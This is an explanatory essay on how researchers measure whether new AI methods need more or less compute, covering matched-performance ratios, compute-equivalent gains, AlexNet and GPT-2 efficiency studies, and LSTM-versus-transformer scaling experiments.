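# Measuring whether new AI methods need more or less compute when tasks and benchmarks change

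## What it means to say a new AI method needs more or less compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to build or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The basic methods of AI have changed several times. Programmers once wrote rules by hand for recognising images or spoken words. Later, engineers designed the measurements to take from an image, and a simple statistical method used them to classify it. From about 2012, deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large collections of examples, took over most of this work. After each change, people ask whether the new method needs more or less compute than the one it replaced.

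Whether a new AI method needs more or less compute than an old one can depend on the level of performance required. The new method may need forty times as much compute as the old one to reach mediocre performance, but about a third as much to reach a level slightly above what the old one can comfortably manage.

Forecasts of advanced AI depend heavily on whether new methods need more or less compute. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast called Bio Anchors. She estimated how many FLOP it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do whatever a human mind can, and how fast the AI industry's supply of FLOP was growing. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explains, she could then find the date when supply would meet the requirement by simple division. Training GPT-3, the most advanced system of 2020, had taken about 10^23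 FLOP. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, rates Cotra's premises as impressively correct and her conclusion as twenty years too late.

The problem with Cotra's forecast seems to lie more in her estimate of the compute AGI requires than in her estimate of the compute available. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, puts her original median date at around 2050 in its newsletter. It suggests this may have been over a decade too late because she underestimated how fast better software would cut the compute needed. A LessWrong post, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues more harshly that estimating the compute AGI requires is the hard part of the exercise and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It also reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, kept her model but used his own figure for the compute required.

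Cotra held that her estimate would still be a useful median even if AGI came from a method very different from today's. Her forecast therefore depends on compute requirements carrying over, at least roughly, from one paradigm (a family of methods with a shared basic approach) to the next, and people disagree about whether they do.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods using growing amounts of computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects that whatever replaces large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) will reach human level on something like one consumer gaming graphics card, including training from scratch. This is a guess based on his views about what the brain computes, and he does not defend it in that essay. Scott Alexander expects something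 in between. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he argues that AI companies will turn to a new paradigm only when scaling up LLMs stops improving results. He expects them to already own the computers to run it at full size, so progress would resume from where LLMs left off, at about the same rate.

Sutton and Byrnes could both be right, because Sutton's claim is about which methods win once compute is plentiful, while Byrnes's is about how much compute it takes to reach human level. A method might reach human level with very little compute and still improve with every further unit. Alexander's argument depends on a more specific claim, that the new method starts improving at about the point where the old one stops. All three claims are about the shape of the curve of performance against compute.

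### What people count, and against what

Training compute is the compute used to produce a system. By convention, it includes only the final training run, not the failed runs and small experiments that came before. Compute at use, also called inference compute or test-time compute, is the compute the system uses each time it answers a question or chooses a move. This includes any search through possible moves and any long reasoning before the answer.

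Both of these are amounts of compute, not speeds. The speed of Byrnes's gaming card, in FLOP per second, gives an amount of training compute only once we know how long the card runs. Byrnes also gives a relative amount, about a thousandth of the compute developers were using to train LLMs in 2022.

How big a change must be to count as a new paradigm is partly a matter of taste. Hand-written rules, hand-designed features with a simple classifier, and deep learning are clearly different paradigms. Alexander lists finer steps on the way to modern LLMs, including the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017) and chain-of-thought reasoning (2024). He treats them as branchings in an evolutionary tree, so a "new paradigm" could share a recent ancestor with LLMs or a very distant one. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced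 an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network). This change was very important, but it took place within the deep-learning paradigm because both designs are neural networks that learn from data. Much of the careful measurement concerns smaller changes like this one, and applying its results to a change of paradigm requires a further argument.

A benchmark is a standard test with a scoring rule, such as a set of labelled photographs or maths problems, on which researchers compare systems. The threshold is the score at which they compare two methods. Near the top of the scale, a method may reach its performance ceiling, a score that it does not pass however much compute it gets. The benchmark may also saturate, which happens when the leading systems all score so high that the test no longer separates them. When scores are flat, it can be hard to tell from the scores alone whether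 the method or the test is responsible.

### A method is a curve

A method's score usually improves with more compute, so how much compute it needs depends on the score it has to reach. Describing the method fully requires the whole curve of score against compute. Epoch AI draws this curve as a line, with capability on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal axis. Better software moves the line to the left, so the same capability takes less compute. If the new line is parallel to the old one on a logarithmic compute scale, compute falls by the same factor at every capability level, and that factor describes the whole improvement. Epoch AI warns that the lines may not be parallel.

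An example shows how much hangs on that. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose that an old method, after training with C units of compute, makes errors on a share of test items equal to

20% + 80% · C^(-1/2)

and that a new method's error is

200% · C^(-1/4).

The old method does well with little compute, but its error never falls below 20%. Each fourfold increase in compute halves only the error above that level. The new method needs sixteen times as much compute to halve its error, but that error can keep falling toward zero. The formula for its error gives 100% at 16 units of compute, so it makes sense only from there upward.

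| Error held fixed | Old method's compute | New method's compute | New divided by old | Old divided by new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16 | 625 | 39 | 0.026 |
| 25% | 256 | 4,096 | 16 | 0.063 |
| 20.5% | 25,600 | about 9,060 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| 20% | out of reach | 10,000 | none | none |
| 10% | out of reach | 160,000 | none | none |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only.*

The column "new divided by old" gives the matched-performance ratio, which is the new method's compute divided by the old method's at the same score. A ratio below 1 means the new method needs less compute. The new method needs 39 times more compute than the old one to reach 40% error, but 2.8 times less to reach 20.5%. Researchers who choose different thresholds can therefore correctly report opposite results for the same two methods. The curves cross at about 8,430 units, where both methods have 20.9% error, so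 a small change in the threshold near that point can reverse the result.

At 20% error and below there is no ratio, because the old method cannot reach those error rates with any amount of compute. The formal definitions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) include the same edge case: when the old method plateaus, the comparison may be undefined at some thresholds or, speaking loosely, the old method requires infinite compute. Calling this an infinite saving would confuse two findings, that the old method cannot do something at all and that the new method does it with less compute. Only the second gives a forecaster information about falling requirements.

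Sutton's history fits this picture fairly well. By his account, building human knowledge into a system always helps in the short term, then plateaus, and the breakthrough comes from a method that scales with computation. The first method's curve starts well and levels off, and the second method's curve overtakes it. Sutton does not establish where the curves cross, or how much compute the later method would have needed to match the earlier one's best result.

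People often compare how much compute the leading systems of each era used, which is different from how much compute each method needs to reach a given score. The frontier-compute ratio divides the compute of the leading new system by that of the leading old one, whatever score each reached. For example, if developers last ran the old method at 256 units (25% error) and have now run the new one at 160,000 units (10% error), the ratio is 625. If the new method needed only 16 times more compute to match the old system's score, most of the increase came from reaching a lower error. If the old method's developers had had a larger budget and run it at 25,600 units, the ratio would be about 6, with no change in either method. The ratio therefore depends on budgets at least as much as on methods, but it is still the right number for someone who wants to know how much compute the next leading systems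 will use.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Much of the recent literature uses the inverse of the matched-performance ratio, called the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times as much compute the older method, called the reference method, would need to match the improved one. The last column of the table gives the gain for the invented example. A gain below 1 means that the new method needs more compute than the old one to reach that score.

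Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the measure for a practical reason. They wanted to compare techniques that developers apply to a language model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser, and each technique came with results on its own benchmark in its own units. Nobody can say whether ten points on a maths test are worth more than ten points on a knowledge quiz. So they converted every improvement into training compute:

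1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance without the technique.
2. Measure its performance with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would bring a model without the technique up to that improved performance.
4. The gain is C′/C.

Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results, so they could often give only a lower bound. They also say that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute, because extra training tends to help across many tasks, while the techniques are often narrow.

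Gundlach and colleagues made the measure into a function. For an old method and a new one, the function f satisfies this condition: training the new method with compute C/f(C) gives the same performance as training the old method with compute C. In the invented example the old method with 256 units reaches 25% error. The new method needs 4,096 units for that, so f(256) is 256/4,096, or one sixteenth. In general, if e is the old method's error at C, written as a fraction, the new method needs 16/e^4 units to match it, which gives

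f(C) = C · e^4 / 16.

As C grows, e settles at 0.2 and f(C) approaches C/10,000. The gain is scale-dependent because it keeps rising with compute, even though neither method has improved. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes compute-independent advances, which help at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly when more compute is available. The paper treats low and high compute as a continuum for this purpose.

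Measuring a scale-dependent gain at one point and treating it as a constant can produce badly wrong forecasts. Applying the one sixteenth from 256 units at 25,600 gives a forecast that the new method will need 409,600 units to match the old one, when it needs about 9,060. The small experiment was accurate, but the forecast is too high by a factor of 45. Byrnes relies on a version of this point when he dismisses today's curves as a guide to the next paradigm, since researchers have already plotted LSTMs and transformers and found that their curves differ. This supports his claim that the curve can change, but it gives no reason to think the change will be toward very little compute.

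The two definitions can also give different results. Suppose both methods get 10,000 units. Gundlach's function takes the old method's error at that budget (20.8%) and calculates how much compute the new one needs to match it, which is about 8,550 units, a gain of 1.17. Davidson's procedure takes the new method's error (20%) and calculates how much compute the old one would need to match it. No amount is enough, so the gain is infinite or undefined. If the gain were constant, both would give the same number.

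The measured gain also depends on the reference method. Suppose a third invented method needs exactly half the compute of the new one at every score. Its gain over the new method is 2 at any scale. Its gain over the old method is 0.05 at 40% error and 5.7 at 20.5% error, and it keeps rising as error falls. A developer who trains ever larger versions of the third method can report rapid progress or none, depending on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues make this argument about real language models, and it is the reason to distrust any rate of progress reported without its reference method.

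### Four choices behind every answer

A claim that a new method needs more or less compute depends on four choices, whether or not its author mentions them: which score to hold fixed, whether to count the compute used to run the model as well as to train it, how to treat data and human labour, and which benchmark to use.

The ratio of two methods' compute can be calculated only at a score both methods reach, so the weaker method usually limits which score is used. Researchers tend to pick the older system's published result or, as Gundlach and colleagues did in some of their tests, the best score that every variant in the experiment can reach. This is sensible, but it leaves out scores that only the new method can reach, and those scores may be the reason anyone adopted it.

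Whether to count compute at use depends on how many times people will use the system. In the 20.5% row of the table, the new method saves about 16,500 units in training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each answer takes 0.01 units with the old system and 0.05 with the new one. After roughly 410,000 answers, the new method will have used more compute in total. The difference can be more lopsided in real cases. Among the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed is a verifier, a second model that rates 100 candidate solutions to a maths problem and submits the best. Its compute-equivalent gain is above 26, and it takes a one-time addition of only about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each answer then takes about 200 times as much compute. That increase matters little to a laboratory that wants to show once that a model can solve a hard problem, but it matters a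 great deal to a company with millions of customers. Published figures do not always separate training compute from compute at use. Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that of three well-known and nearly identical efficiency rates, two concern training and one concerns use.

Data and human labour can substitute for compute, but a FLOP count includes neither. Sutton's explanation for hand-built systems is that researchers treated the available computation as fixed, which left human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve. Those systems used little compute but took years of expert work. Davidson and colleagues likewise say that they did not estimate human labour. Data can also hide the compute used to produce it. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of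 the capabilities of a language model called BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute. That is more than a thirtyfold reduction if only DistilBERT's own training is counted. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, and including BERT's training brings the total to 103%. Which figure is right depends on whether BERT would have existed anyway.

The choice of benchmark can change the size of a gain by orders of magnitude, or make it disappear. InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences between answers. Davidson and colleagues put its compute-equivalent gain above 3,900 on tests of instruction following and above 130 on some other language benchmarks, but found no gain on many more, so an average would mean little. Comparisons across decades are harder still because benchmarks saturate and researchers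 replace them. An old system and its distant successor may have no test in common on which to hold the score fixed. Epoch AI names the shortage of long-lived capability measures as one reason why estimates of progress are so uncertain.

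## Retraining newer methods to an older system's score

Researchers can hold the score fixed by training later methods until they match a famous old system's score on a test still in use, then counting the operations each method needed. The matched-performance ratio then comes from real training runs, so researchers don't have to guess how either method's score changes with compute.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used this method for image recognition. Their older system was AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks, and they tested models on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in which a system has to name the object shown. They trained 15 models themselves, including AlexNet, mostly from public code with its suggested settings. For a sixteenth, EfficientNet-b0 (2019), they used its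 developers' figures. The target was the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet, which means that the right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs. The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%, perhaps partly because its developers tested the network differently.

They calculated each model's training compute as

FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs needed to reach the target,

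where an epoch is one pass through the 1.28 million training photographs. During training a network first computes an answer for each image and then works backwards to adjust its weights, which takes about twice as many operations again. AlexNet's total is therefore 3 × 0.77 billion × 1.28 million × 90 epochs, or about 2.66 × 10^17 FLOP.

| Model | Billion FLOP per answer | Epochs to reach target | Training compute (10^15 FLOP) | Gain over AlexNet |
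|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 7.98 | 12 | 368 | 0.72 |
| AlexNet | 0.77 | 90 | 266 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.86 | 8 | 119 | 2.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 2.00 | 8 | 61 | 4.3 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (1x) | 0.14 | 20 | 10.8 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 0.39 | 4 | 6.0 | 44 |

*Selected models from Hernandez and Brown. They label the totals as teraflop/s-days, but the arithmetic works only in units of 10^15 FLOP.*

By 2019, matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute than training AlexNet had, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical rate of improvement in chips, gave an 11-fold gain over the same period. Most of EfficientNet's saving came from needing only 4 passes through the photographs, compared with AlexNet's 90. It also used about half as many operations per image.

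The 44-fold fall is based on the model that needed the least compute at each date, so the compute figure can never go up. Individual models could still need more compute than AlexNet. VGG-11, released in 2014, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed more compute at every level of accuracy, while GoogLeNet, released the same year, did not need more compute than AlexNet.

The figure of 44 is also fairly uncertain, and Hernandez and Brown think it is more likely too low than too high. They calculate that the gain would have been 30 if AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 of its 90 epochs, when it had already reached 78.8%. Changing how quickly the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) shrank during training often improved the newer models' measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, without meaningfully changing their final accuracy. Newer networks are also bigger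 than they need to be to match AlexNet's score, because developers build them for higher scores. When Hernandez and Brown shrank a ResNet-50, it reached the target with 2.1 times less compute.

Like most such counts, Hernandez and Brown's covers only the final training run, so it leaves out the automated search over network designs that produced EfficientNet. It also misses savings from running the same operations for less money, for example by using less precise numbers. In DawnBench, a contest to train a network to ResNet-50's accuracy, the cost fell 184-fold within about a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. At the same accuracy, Hernandez and Brown found a 10-fold fall in operations over four years. Cheaper cloud computing, newer chips and fuller use of each chip account for much of the difference. Counting the compute used to run trained networks would not have reversed their result, because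 operations per answer at AlexNet's accuracy also fell, by 18-fold in five years.

Hernandez and Brown added four comparisons from other fields, using published compute totals and developers' information about how far into training each new system passed the old score. The transformer matched Seq2Seq, an LSTM-based translation system from 2014, on an English-to-French test after about 20% of a run that took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP in total. Seq2Seq had taken about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP, so the compute needed fell by a factor of 61 in three years. Compared with GNMT, a later translation system, it fell by a factor of 9 in one year. AlphaZero matched the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero with about 8 times less compute, also after a year. A second training run of OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, needed 5 times less compute than the original two months earlier, though the original used some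 of its compute because the game changed during its ten months of training. Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing the Go and Dota rates with the others, since each came from one research group over a short time.

The translation result is the most relevant to a change of method because it involves a move from an LSTM to a transformer. It shows the compute needed falling much faster than the image results do. But this reduction was measured at Seq2Seq's score, and it could be quite different at a better score.

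### How much the target matters

To check whether their result depended on the target accuracy, Hernandez and Brown repeated the image comparison at ResNet-50's accuracy, 92.9% top-5. The compute needed halved every 17 months, instead of every 16 months at the original target. This is only somewhat reassuring, because it adds just one target and covers a different span of years.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) argue that a rate measured this way depends heavily on the target. They fitted a formula to published ImageNet results and used it to calculate how quickly the required compute fell at five targets for top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first guess. The last column converts each halving time into a yearly rate.

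| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time of required compute (months) | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0-fold |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000-fold |

The invented example in the previous section had the same pattern. An old model can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so the newer method saves little. A hard target may be near or above the best score the old model can reach, so the saving is huge or impossible to calculate.

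Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the choice of target can change the estimate by about a factor of ten. Nearly all of that difference comes from the bottom row, where the target is 88%. Between targets of 60% and 84%, the halving time shortens by less than a third. The best systems at the time reached only about 87% without extra training data, so the 88% row is an extrapolation that hardly any model in their data could inform, and they caution that the formula may fail outside the range of its data. The 250,000-fold yearly fall is better read as a sign that the old methods could barely reach that score than as a rate of progress. For moderate targets, their results suggest that the choice matters, but not by a huge amount. The halving times of 16 and 17 months that Hernandez and Brown measured are consistent with that.

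The estimates disagree even when the accuracy targets are nearly the same. At 60%, close to AlexNet's top-1 accuracy of about 63%, the fitted formula gives a halving time about half as long as the one Hernandez and Brown measured. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that retraining hides some gains, because an old network rebuilt with modern software benefits from that software too. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge a similar problem with their copy of AlexNet, which started training from better initial weights than the original.

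### Rebuilding a network from 1989

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy revisited a much older landmark, a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. He asked how far the error would fall if he added modern techniques to a network of the same size, trained on the same amount of data, rather than trying to match the old score.

The network was tiny, with about 9,760 adjustable weights, and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and takes about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so he made replacements by shrinking digits from MNIST, a later collection. His copy of the 1989 system misread 4.09% of the test digits, compared with 5.00% in the original paper.

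He then changed one thing after another. A modern loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) let the network fit its training images perfectly, but the test error rose slightly to 4.38%. AdamW, a newer procedure for adjusting the weights, brought it down to 3.59%. The biggest gain came from randomly shifting the training images by up to a pixel, so that the network rarely saw exactly the same image twice. This cut the error to 2.19%. Finally, he added a simpler activation function and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to stop it from memorising examples, and the error fell to 1.59%.

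The new techniques cut the error by more than half without more data, and compute at use did not rise because the network stayed the same size. But the last two changes needed 80 passes through the data instead of 23, which took about 3.5 times as much training compute. Karpathy found that extra passes alone did not substantially help the old version, so the improvement came from the new techniques. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the result as requiring no additional compute or data, which is not true of training compute.

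He also trained the 1989 recipe on about seven times as many images for 100 passes, using roughly 30 times its original training compute, but its error fell only to 2.74%. This suggests that the modern recipe has a large advantage at any error below 2.74%, and that the old one might never have reached 1.59% on its original data.

Karpathy could not get one modern technique, the Vision Transformer (a transformer adapted to images), to match the 1989 network after shrinking it to roughly the same number of weights and operations. The 1989 network is convolutional, so its structure already assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together. A Vision Transformer mostly has to learn that from data, and 7,291 small pictures probably don't teach it enough. Erdil and Besiroglu compare this to an algorithm with a large fixed overhead whose running time grows slowly with the size of the problem, which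 makes it slower on small problems and faster on large ones. The design behind many of the best image systems of the 2020s may therefore have needed more compute than its predecessor to reach a 1989 score, if it could reach that score at all on so little data.

### GPT-2 for $73

*Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison for language models. It estimates that training the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, cost about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for a week. Karpathy's own small project, nanochat, beat GPT-2's score in about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. The score is CORE, an average over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, on which GPT-2 gets 0.2565.

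That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, but it is a fall in dollars. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests how the 600 might break down:

- 6 from cheaper hardware
- 5 from better learning algorithms
- 2.5 from optimisations that get more out of the same chips
- 8 from better training data

He offers this as a plausibility check and says he did not look at the details. If it is right, only the factors for algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, so compute fell about 40-fold, or about 5-fold with the data also held fixed. Comparing the same two systems can therefore give a reduction of 600-fold, 40-fold or 5-fold, depending on which factors are counted.

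The split isn't firmly established. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* makes a similar estimate for an earlier rebuild of GPT-2, which Karpathy did in 2024 for $672. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 to hardware, 3 to using fewer operations, and the remaining factor of a bit more than 2 to better use of the chips. He calculates the hardware factor from list prices and chip speeds. Applied to nanochat, it would leave a factor of about 60 for everything else, compared with Byrnes's 100. Gundlach also notes that estimates of GPT-2's training compute depend on how many times the model went through its data. He assumes ten passes, but thinks the true number could be three times higher or lower.

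The cost has fallen further since. nanochat keeps a public leaderboard of the time needed to beat GPT-2's score, which fell from 3.04 hours in late January 2026 to 2.76 hours a week later. RepoPilot, a service that summarises code repositories, gives 1.65 hours on 14 March 2026 as the latest entry. At Karpathy's price of $24 an hour, that is about $40, or roughly 1,100 times less than GPT-2 cost. The gains came partly from switching to 8-bit arithmetic and partly from using a different training dataset. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic makes each operation faster but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so the saving would not appear in an operation count.

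A related contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, holds more things fixed. Contestants all train a model of about 124 million weights on the same collection of web text, using eight H100 GPUs, until its validation loss (how badly it predicts text it has not seen) drops to 3.28. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, over which the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. When METR (2026) used the contest to test AI agents in July, the list had reached record 82, but the agents started from record 78, a run of 85.56 seconds.

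In this contest, training time is a reasonable stand-in for compute. Gundlach estimated how many operations the records used, with help from AI tools, and found that everything other than fewer operations contributed only about a factor of 1.1 to the speedup. A 31-fold fall in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year. Gundlach instead treats the contest's starting recipe as a stand-in for 2019 methods and spreads the gain over seven years, which gives 1.6-fold a year. The slower rate seems better because many of the early records used techniques that other researchers had already published. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to imported ideas, 3.0 to adapted ones and only 1.6 to ideas invented in the contest.

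It is less clear that these gains carry over to bigger models. METR cautions that training a model with 124 million weights probably looks very different from training one with over 100 billion, and Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of its tricks are unlikely to scale. But Muon, a procedure for adjusting weights that came out of the speedrun, has since been used in large models such as Kimi K2, and Gundlach finds that the speedrun's recipes save nearly as much on a model of 1.5 billion weights. To exclude tricks that don't scale, the nanochat leaderboard requires that an improvement work across model sizes.

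### Scores the old system never reached

All of these comparisons start from a score that an earlier system had already reached. The 44-fold figure therefore measures how much the compute needed to match AlexNet's score fell after 2012, but not how much more or less compute AlexNet itself needed than the hand-designed systems it replaced.

Hernandez and Brown think that the missing part is probably the larger one. When a system first does something new, they argue, it may rely on ideas that require far less compute than scaling up earlier methods would. For example, they guess that DQN, an early program that learned to play Atari games, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go at AlphaGo's level if it had been scaled up. Nobody ran that experiment, and they acknowledge that if the old method is bad enough (brute-force search, say), the estimated saving becomes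 too large to be meaningful.

The argument also assumes that the new method needs less compute than the old one to reach the new score. This is likely when the old method is near the highest score it can reach, but the assumption can't be checked with this design.

People still apply these ratios to scores that nobody tested. Hernandez and Brown do so in a passage they label as more speculative than the rest. They multiply the 25-fold gain at AlexNet's level up to 2018 by a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs, and estimate that the largest experiments had 7.5 million times more "effective compute" in 2018 than in 2012. They expect 25 to be an underestimate for the most advanced systems, and they may be right. But the multiplication assumes that a gain measured at 79.1% accuracy on photographs also holds for systems that play Go and translate French, at scores far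 beyond what a 2012 network could reach.

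## Giving an old method the compute of a new one

Researchers can find out how an old network would perform at modern scale by training it with far more compute than its inventors had. Gundlach and colleagues did this on a small scale for language models. They trained LSTMs and transformers with increasing amounts of compute and compared the two scaling curves.

They wanted to know which inventions could add up to the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that an earlier estimate, based on records of published models, had found between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's newsletter describes the same problem with a later pair of models, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs, but a tenfold gain each year, the newsletter's own best guess, would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient.

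The first step was to remove the improvements from a small modern transformer and measure how much more compute it then needed for the same result. No single improvement saved as much as a factor of 4 in compute. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range, and applying it before each layer instead of after gave a gain of about 1.9-fold. Training with AdamW instead of the older SGD (stochastic gradient descent) gave 1.67-fold. Three learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%. All the tested changes together came to less than 10-fold, and the untested ones are estimated, from other papers, to be worth less than another 10-fold.

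At small scale, a decade of inventions seems to have improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of 100, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some inventions help much more at large scale, so they trained three designs at a range of sizes to test this.

| | LSTM | Retro transformer | Modern transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | One layer, of a kind available in 2012 | Modern transformer with four later improvements undone | Current standard components |
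| Millions of weights | 1.6 to 11.2 | 1.6 to 29 | 1.6 to 29 |

The retro transformer lacks four improvements, which concern its activation function, normalisation, tracking of word order, and learning-rate schedule. All three designs learned from C4, a large collection of web text. Even the largest model has only about a fiftieth as many weights as the largest GPT-2. The team used eight V100 chips, which were several years old.

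They compared the models by validation loss. No model can predict exactly what a person will write next, so some loss always remains, and they put this floor at 1.9. They then fitted a power law to the part above the floor:

loss − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, A is a constant, and the exponent α tells us how quickly more compute helps. If two designs have the same exponent, one needs a fixed multiple of the other's compute at every loss. If the exponents differ, the compute-equivalent gain is

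f(C) = K · C^(1 − α_old/α_new),

where C is the old design's compute and K is a constant. This grows without limit when the new design has the larger exponent.

The modern and retro transformers had almost the same exponent, so the refinements since 2017 gave a roughly constant gain. The LSTM's exponent was clearly smaller. Gundlach and colleagues have since revised the paper, and many of the figures in circulation, including those Epoch AI quotes, come from the first version.

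| Comparison | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's gain over LSTM at 3.4 above the floor | 6.28 | 7.9 |
| Transformer's gain over LSTM at 2.5 above the floor | 26 | 29 |
| Transformer's gain over LSTM at 2017 compute levels | 91 | about 77 |
| Total gain, 2012 to 2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |

The gains of 7.9 and 29 come from small models that are bad at predicting text. Their losses of 3.4 and 2.5 above the floor correspond to total losses of 5.3 and 4.4. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun stop at 3.28, although on different text. The lower two rows are extrapolations to much larger training runs.

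Other estimates roughly support an advantage of tens of times in 2017, though they suggest that 77 may be somewhat high. In Hernandez and Brown's translation comparisons, the transformer's advantage was 61-fold over Seq2Seq but only 9-fold over GNMT, a later system also built from LSTMs. Sanderson and colleagues put the advantage at 20- to 50-fold for runs of about 10^19 FLOP.

The total of 3,360 combines the switch to transformers with smaller gains and one other change that matters more at large scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model. Two years later, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that it was better to increase the model and its training text equally. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the value of this correction, which gives a gain of only about 1.07 at 10^18 FLOP but 3.7 at 1.3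 × 10^22, their figure for the largest runs of 2023. The gain required no new kind of network, and it would have been too small to notice in a small experiment.

Gundlach and colleagues say that they can account for the majority of the earlier estimate. That is true on a logarithmic scale, which is a sensible way to measure gains that multiply. On that scale, 3,360 is about 81% of the way from 1 to 22,000. But a factor of 6.5 is still unexplained. In the first version of the paper, where the missing factor was about 3, they suggested that better data, better ways of dividing text into pieces, and many small inventions might explain it.

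### Progress of 63% a year, or none

The revised paper also shows how much a rate of progress depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of model every year with more compute each time, and they calculate how fast the model's compute-equivalent gain grows. The model is a modern mixture-of-experts transformer, which sends each piece of text through only some parts of the network.

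The gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it stays at 2 when measured against a dense transformer, which uses its whole network for every piece of text. The developer's models are the same in both calculations, and the developer invented nothing after the first year.

The 63% annual rise in the gain comes entirely from using more compute, so measured progress would stop if the developer stopped increasing compute. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute of the largest training runs grows 4.2-fold a year. For the gain to rise by 63% when compute C rises 4.2-fold, it has to grow roughly as C^0.34, so each tenfold increase in compute raises the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by a factor of about 2.2.

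This matters for forecasts that treat better algorithms and more compute as separate sources of progress. Researchers who measure efficiency growth while budgets are rising, then assume it will continue when budgets are flat, will probably overestimate future gains. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on chips or energy could also slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI finds the argument suggestive but points out that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependent algorithms would.

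The result also bears on whether researchers would notice a new paradigm. In the first version of the paper, the transformer's advantage is a factor of about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and more than 100 at 10^23. A researcher with little compute could have tried transformers and found only a modest improvement. Another method might do worse than its predecessor in small trials and better in large ones, and researchers who can run only small trials would drop it. Epoch AI suggests that two more recent techniques, training on human preferences and training models to reason at length, would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. It also quotes an OpenAI researcher on the opposite problem, that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

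The same finding means that large developers gain more than small ones from a scale-dependent invention. At around 10^18 FLOP, the first version of the paper estimated that algorithms improved about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold it gives for Moore's law over the same period. So for someone with a small budget, better chips may have mattered more than better algorithms.

### How far the LSTM result can be stretched

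The 3,360-fold total relies on a long extrapolation. As Epoch AI points out, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the LSTM's line has to be extended by more than five orders of magnitude to reach the largest runs of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their lines to runs of 10^16 FLOP and above. If they did the same for the LSTM, its slope comes from runs spanning about one order of magnitude.

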